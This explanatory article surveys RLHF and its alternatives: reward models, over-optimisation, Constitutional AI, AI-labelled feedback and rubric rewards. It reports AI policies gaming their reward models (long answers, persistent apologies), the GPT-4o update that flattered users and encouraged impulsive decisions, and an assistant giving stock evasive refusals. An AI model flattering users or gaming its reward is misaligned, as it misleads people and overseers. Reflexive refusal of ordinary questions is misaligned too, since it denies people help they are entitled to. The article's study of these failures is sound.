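# Methods for post-training language models with human feedback: RLHF and its alternatives

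## What post-training with human feedback is

Post-training follows pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's development, in which the model learns to predict text. In post-training with human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers and adjust the model to make the kinds of answers people prefer more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the chatbot with RLHF. Several alternatives now exist, and developers often combine them.

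### From predicting text to answering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("learn" and "-ing", for instance). Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Drawing one token, appending it and repeating the step produces a response. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

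π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights to raise the probability of an enormous collection of documents. For Meta's Llama 3, the collection contained more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The resulting base model is good at continuing text, but a continuation is often a poor answer. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with more quiz questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The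 model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the position of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Scaling up a language model does not fix this by itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

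Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers gather demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and continue training the model on them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally excludes the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict prompts. After SFT the model responds like an assistant, which may be enough for narrow uses.

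SFT is still imitation, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three limits of this approach. The loss doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from the choice of one synonym over another. It also raises the probability of every demonstration, including the bad ones. During training the model always predicts the next token of a text written by a person, but in use it has to build on its own earlier tokens, which can lead to situations the demonstrations never covered.

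### Judging instead of writing

Writing a good demonstration takes skill and time. Grading a response on a scale is quicker, but in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores. In experiments on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons don't need a shared scale, because the labeller only has to decide which of two responses is better.

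Each such decision produces a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example of the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old." One response begins "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969" and describes the descent and the collection of samples. The other begins "People built a special rocket to go to the moon" and tells how two astronauts walked around and came home safely. Both are accurate, but a labeller who keeps the child in mind marks the second as chosen. The pair then contains information about tone and audience that would be very hard to write down as a formula. "Chosen" means only that a response is better than the other one in the pair, so both can be wrong.

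Comparisons are easier to give than scores, but they are still noisy. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In earlier work, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on the best of four texts in only about 60% of cases, where random guessing would give 25%.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

The method took its modern form in work on simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate or define. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for what the agent does, and a person cannot score thousands of hours of play. So the researchers showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a reward function to the answers, and trained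 the agent to maximise the fitted reward. Each choice took three to five seconds, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used 5,000 comparisons to train it to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarisation, where a model trained with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, perhaps because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

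Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length cut their preference rate by about 5 percentage points. The team could not afford to collect as much high-quality demonstration data, so the result does not show whether comparisons work better than demonstrations at the same cost.

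In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a wide range of instructions, using it to build InstructGPT from GPT-3. Their work established the three-step pipeline that later work starts from.

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This is the SFT step.
2. **A reward model from comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, which makes it a cheap way to collect comparisons. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score.
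3. **Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts that carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted the weights towards higher scores.

Developers can repeat the last two steps by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. OpenAI did this a little, but most of its comparisons used outputs from SFT models.

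Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. Those figures reflect the whole pipeline, including SFT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what comparisons and PPO added. Scores fell on several public language benchmarks, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the PPO step. The labellers who judged the final models were largely the people whose preferences had been used to train them, which could have biased the results, but a separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

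### The shared objective

Most of the methods in this field pursue one objective, or something close to it:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates, and r(x, y) is the response's reward, which in classic RLHF is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and responses. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this movement. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to generate a certain response, the log ratio is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that response's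 reward by 0.3 points.

Stiennon and colleagues explain that the KL term keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the story-writing experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only style, and the researchers also relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution on paper:

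π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one scores a single point higher. The best policy favours the higher-scoring response by 1.1 to 1 when β = 10, 2.7 to 1 when β = 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1. Nobody can compute the formula directly, because it requires a sum over every possible response, so practical methods approximate this policy in different ways.

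Too large a β therefore keeps the policy close to the SFT model, so training improves it little. If β is too small, the policy can be optimised too heavily for the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what people want. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, their quality fell while the predicted preference did not, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. This is called over-optimisation, and no formula gives the β that avoids it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, note that practitioners usually find the value by training several models with different settings, which is expensive when the models are large.

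### Where the responses come from

Some vocabulary is needed to tell the methods apart, and the literature does not use all of it consistently.

A *rollout* is a response sampled from the policy for use in training. If the training prompt is "Write a haiku about rain" and the policy writes one, the haiku is a rollout.

An *online* method trains on responses sampled from the model during training. In the PPO step of InstructGPT, for example, the model generates a batch of responses, the algorithm updates the model's weights using scores for those responses, and the updated model generates the next batch. An *offline* method trains on a fixed dataset collected beforehand. For example, a developer might download 60,000 preference pairs and train on them without generating any new responses from the model.

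*On-policy* and *off-policy* describe individual samples. A haiku generated by the current weights is on-policy, but it becomes off-policy once the weights change. A haiku from another company's model is off-policy from the start. Online training can therefore be slightly off-policy. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch of rollouts, with one update per pass, so only the first update used samples from the current weights. Lambert notes that people use "on-policy" more loosely for preference data, where it often means only that the responses came from the same family of models.

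The early papers also use "online" and "offline" to describe how human labels are collected. In their "offline" runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected every comparison before reinforcement learning began, but the policy still trained on its own fresh responses, so the method is online in the sense used here. Continuing to collect labels during training made no difference on the style tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, however, people preferred the policy trained with fresh labels to the offline one 71% of the time.

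*Best-of-n* means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the model writes four haiku, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The weights do not change, so the model must generate n responses for every answer. Selection still changes the distribution of responses. Stiennon and colleagues give its KL divergence from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and only 6.6 for n = 2,048, the largest value they tried. One of their PPO policies had a KL of 250. At equal average reward, labellers judged best-of-n and PPO outputs to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

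### What separates the methods

In InstructGPT, judgements about which responses were better came from contractors, by way of a reward model. A developer can also ask another language model to compare responses, or can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on a piece of code.

The responses being judged may come from the current policy, an older checkpoint, or unrelated models whose outputs are in a public dataset.

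Methods differ in how they use the judgement to change the weights. PPO samples responses and raises or lowers their probabilities according to their scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and computes its update directly from preference pairs. An even simpler method is to pick the best of several responses and run SFT on it.

A method combines answers to these questions, and many combinations are possible. DPO was originally offline, but a developer can also run it on response pairs that the current policy has just produced. An experiment that compares PPO with DPO trained on a fixed dataset changes both the update rule and the source of the responses, so a difference in the results could come from either.

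## Reward models: turning human comparisons into a score

A reinforcement learning run can produce hundreds of thousands of responses, far more than labellers could judge during training. RLHF therefore uses a reward model, which learns from a limited set of human comparisons and then scores new responses automatically. Errors in the comparisons, or in what the reward model learned from them, can affect the policy's behaviour.

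### Collecting comparisons

A labeller usually sees a prompt with two responses and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert describes a common five-point version: A much better, A better, tie, B better, B much better. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. An exception was Meta's Llama 2, whose training loss required a wider gap in scores where labellers had expressed a stronger preference. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

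Written instructions tell labellers what counts as "better". For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened labellers with a test, trained them, gave them detailed guidelines and answered their questions in a shared chat room. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, labellers prioritised helpfulness in the training data but the other two in the final evaluation. OpenAI also selected labellers partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out, so the "human preferences" lean towards those of the researchers.

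Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, told annotators to look for omissions as well as errors and to focus on major ones. The share of comparisons on which annotators did not disagree rose from 63% to 75%.

Two labellers typically agree on around 70 to 75% of comparisons, where random choices would give 50%. Stiennon and colleagues measured 73% on average, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. In *RMB* (2024), another reward model benchmark, annotators agreed on 86% of harmlessness comparisons but only 70% of helpfulness comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard, 73% agreement would mean that each labeller goes against the majority view about 16% of the time.

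People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They were consistent in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that many slight preferences are close to random.

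Asking several labellers and taking a vote removes some of this noise. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, a vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting makes less sense when the labellers want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several labellers per pair and found substantial disagreement about the winner in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Length was the most common cause. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and labellers split over which they preferred. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

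In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic doubt that some labels may not reflect a stable preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on harmfulness, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They are mainly concerned with value-laden questions, and accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

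### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a labeller perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks whichever looks higher. The formula holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Under this model, disagreement is noise around one shared set of scores, which fits badly with what Zhang and colleagues found.

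Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one preference pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller picked the other response, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Each update raises the chosen response's score relative to the other. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Labels that the model predicted to be unlikely therefore have the largest effect on the scores.

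Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss, because only the difference enters the formula. A developer could add any constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt, and a different constant for every prompt, without changing the fit to the data. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparisons within prompts cannot establish that a recipe scoring 2 is better than a poem scoring 1. Zeng and colleagues note that the scores become unique once the developer fixes the value of one reference response. The ambiguity is not a problem for the objective in the previous section, because adding a constant multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels out.

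In principle, the loss can also represent a split vote. If 73% of labellers prefer response A, the loss is lowest when A scores 1 point higher than the other response, and if they split evenly, it is lowest when the scores are equal. A majority vote loses this information because it gives a narrow win and a unanimous one the same label. But Zhang and colleagues found that even reward models trained on every individual label favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A leading public reward model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 on agreed pairs and 0.76 on pairs that most annotators had called ties. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores, rather than a single number, were better at identifying contested pairs.

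Conflicting labels can also lead a reward model to rely on superficial cues such as text format. This happened in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of public reward models, when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences.

### How a language model becomes a scorer

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, called a head. The language model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers at each token. The head multiplies the numbers at the last token by learned weights and adds them up to give the score. Training adjusts the head and the language model together, so the reward model can use what the language model learned about language and facts during pretraining.

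Lambert reports that developers normally train reward models for only one pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting. Rankings need extra care because all the pairs drawn from one ranking share a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfit when they scattered these pairs through the dataset, so they kept the pairs from each prompt in one batch and averaged their losses.

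A single score combines all the goals, including any that conflict. Llama 2 instead used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety score applied when the prompt was flagged as risky or the response scored poorly on safety, and the helpfulness score applied otherwise. Another approach is to have annotators rate each response on several attributes, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, which uses a five-point scale for qualities including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict each rating by regression, without the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer then chooses how to weight the ratings.

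Generative reward models keep the language model's ability to write. Given instructions, a prompt and one or more responses, they write an assessment that ends with a verdict or a grade. The comparison format that Lambert reproduces includes instructions to explain the reasoning first and to ignore the responses' length and order. Writing out the reasoning lets the model work through a calculation or check a claim before it gives a verdict, and a developer can read the reasoning afterwards. This takes more computation than using a head, because the model must generate many tokens for each judgement instead of only reading the text once. Developers can use an ordinary language model as the judge or train one for the task. Lambert writes that generative reward models still tend to score lower on reward model benchmarks than models with a head.

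### Over-optimisation

A reward model can be accurate on most responses and still make a poor target. The following example adapts one from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A reference model gives a good response 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the reward model scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common responses correctly but overrates the rare one. Applying the exact solution from the previous section, with its penalty strength β, gives these results:

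| Policy | Share of bad responses | Average reward score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light optimisation mostly moves probability from the mediocre response to the good one. Heavy optimisation finds the error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with people would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one this "gold" reward model scored higher as chosen. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy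 against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score's gain R closely followed two curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The number a describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and b describes how quickly that benefit erodes. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses, and falls to zero at d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

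Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly, and for reinforcement learning a hardly changed. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one's. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods.

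Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations. If the proxy's score is the true score plus random noise, selecting high-scoring responses partly selects those whose scores the noise happened to raise. This makes gains smaller than the proxy predicts but would not by itself make quality fall. They attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

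*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure how much additional comparisons help. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The trend held when noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was looser. They selected and reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, and no human judged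 the results, so the rule is untested for full RLHF.

### What policies learn to exploit

The most familiar weakness of reward models is that they overrate long answers. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Lambert also describes policies that produce confident-sounding but no more helpful answers, or repeat rare tokens that happen to score well. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy came to apologise persistently, and the training run collapsed.

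A reward model's preference for agreement with the user is harder to remove, because people often do like agreement and the model learns this correctly from their comparisons. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that human raters, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed the user's mistaken belief to a truthful one.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

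OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's reinforcement learning already combined several reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

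OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's user trials use thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, among other measures, so they probably shared the bias of the new reward signal.

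It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it did not report testing the update without the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has since added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

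### How far the remedies help

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard against over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it did no more than stopping training early would. Policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score at any given KL. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Lambert is more positive about the penalty, writing that a stronger one reduces over-optimisation at a given KL but may require more training steps. Theoretical work by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it does not give the exact limit for a particular model.

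A single score doesn't show how certain the reward model is, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) names as a cause of over-optimisation. To address this, a developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use, say, the lowest of their scores, so that a response scores well only if all of them rate it highly. In experiments modelled on Gao's, this kind of cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation even when 25% of the labels were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because their members tend to make similar mistakes, such as overrating long answers when the labels they all learned from favour them.

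Length correction removes one known bias, the advantage a response gets from being long. In the 2024 experiments on DPO and similar methods, it changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Collecting new labels during training addresses the cause that Gao and colleagues consider most important. As the policy changes, it produces kinds of responses that the reward model was not trained on, and new comparisons of those responses can correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about 1.4 times b·d. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier found that collecting human labels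 during training helped, at least for summaries.

Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages, but few developers can afford that. Lambert estimates that a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks, during which the policy may have changed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a cheaper substitute that feeds the policy's internal representations into the reward model during training, so that the scoring adapts as the policy changes.

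## AI judges, rubrics and checkable answers in place of human labels

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers replace many of them with judgements from language models, sometimes guided by checklists, or with programs that check answers. People still supply the principles, reference answers or tests that all these methods depend on.

### Constitutional AI

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with a language model replacing the human labellers. It began at Anthropic, whose earlier assistant often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a model that would explain its objections instead, and to do so without any human labels for harm.

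In place of those labels they wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles. One asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Training then runs as follows:

1. A model that RLHF has made helpful, but not harmless, answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. In one example the user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
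2. An instruction asks the same model what is harmful about its answer. It writes that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the break-in. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until each prompt has four revisions, with a randomly drawn principle each time.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
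5. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt.
6. A feedback model reads the conversation, one random principle and the two responses, marked A and B. The probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the preference label, so a label can be 70 to 30 instead of all or nothing.
7. A reward model trains on 182,831 of these comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

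The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason before it chose. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to 40–60% worked better.

Crowdworkers rated the finished models as less harmful than RLHF models of similar helpfulness, but the comparison was uneven. These workers had instructions to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, while the workers who labelled the RLHF models' training data did not. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better definition of harmlessness. This also favours the method, because changing the definition means editing a few sentences, whereas RLHF needs a new round of labelling.

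Over-optimisation appeared here too. After too much training, the policy became overly harsh, or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

People still wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and the worked examples that showed the model how to critique and revise, and they provided all the helpfulness labels. The researchers chose the principles ad hoc and thought a wider group should redo them.

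### AI labels against human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of the labels. The team took existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had Google's language model PaLM 2 Large judge the same kind of pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each. The policies and reward models were much smaller PaLM 2 models. Because language models tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, the team queried the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

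Human evaluators then rated the policies:

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Dialogue responses rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and the two policies were about even in head-to-head comparisons. The harmlessness advantage is significant, but evaluators only marked responses as harmless or harmful, so a model could score well by refusing too much. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

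Labels from the best prompt matched the human choice in 78% of summary comparisons, slightly above the 73 to 77% at which people agree with one another. The 78% figure is inflated, however, because the test set contained only pairs on which the human labellers had been confident. Agreement fell to 62.7% with the smallest PaLM 2 model as judge, but evaluators still preferred a policy trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time.

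The same small model worked better as a judge when its scores were used directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. In this method, called direct RLAIF, the judge grades each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from the policy trained with a reward model based on the same judge's labels. One likely reason is that a general-purpose judge, unlike a reward model, is not trained on the initial policy's responses.

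These models are now several generations old. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers a more recent comparison with real annotators, but it measured reward models rather than trained policies. The developers started from a seed reward model and added public preference pairs. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered the pairs and by 2.3 points with human curation.

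A second experiment looked at what made the human labels useful. Annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the data subsets. Giving them AI-written notes on the task and the qualities to look for raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines, code execution and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. The annotators always made the final judgement, but AI helped produce the most valuable labels. This fits with Lee's result. Quick human judgements may be no better than AI ones, and people add more when they check claims carefully.

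*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found another weakness in quick human labels: annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences. AI judges relied on superficial cues in the corresponding test, so using them instead of people would not have solved the problem.

### When the judge is biased

Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not a consistent preference for, say, long answers. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, measured the effect of such a bias by adjusting a small judge model to favour longer summaries, so that it agreed with the target labels only 63% of the time. When they trained a policy with DPO on target labels for 20% of the pairs and biased labels for the rest, its summaries beat the reference summaries 71.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a policy trained only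 on target labels.

Xia and colleagues propose a correction that needs both kinds of label on a small set of pairs:

corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on the small set)

The bracketed term estimates how far the judge's bias distorts the training loss. The method also reweights the small set if its responses came from a different source. This raised the win rate to 74.6%, recovering a little over a quarter of the drop.

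No people took part in this experiment. Claude Haiku 5.5 both supplied the target labels and judged the results, which favours policies trained on its own preferences. The gap was smaller with an AI judge from another company, at 71.9% for the mixed labels, 74.1% after correction and 77.2% for target labels throughout.

### Rubrics

A single verdict does not show which qualities earned it. A rubric splits the judgement into a checklist, usually written for one particular prompt. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

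reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, generated such checklists for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Given each prompt and a reference answer, a strong language model wrote the criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

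One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The table applies a slightly shortened version of the rubric to two invented answers. The first is thorough but recommends 400 mEq. The second says only that the patient should get 150 mEq because correcting everything at once is risky.

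| Criterion | Weight | Thorough, wrong dose | Brief, right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
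| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer easily gets the higher score because the sum lets several minor strengths outweigh one serious error. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums brittle and got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall grade from 1 to 10.

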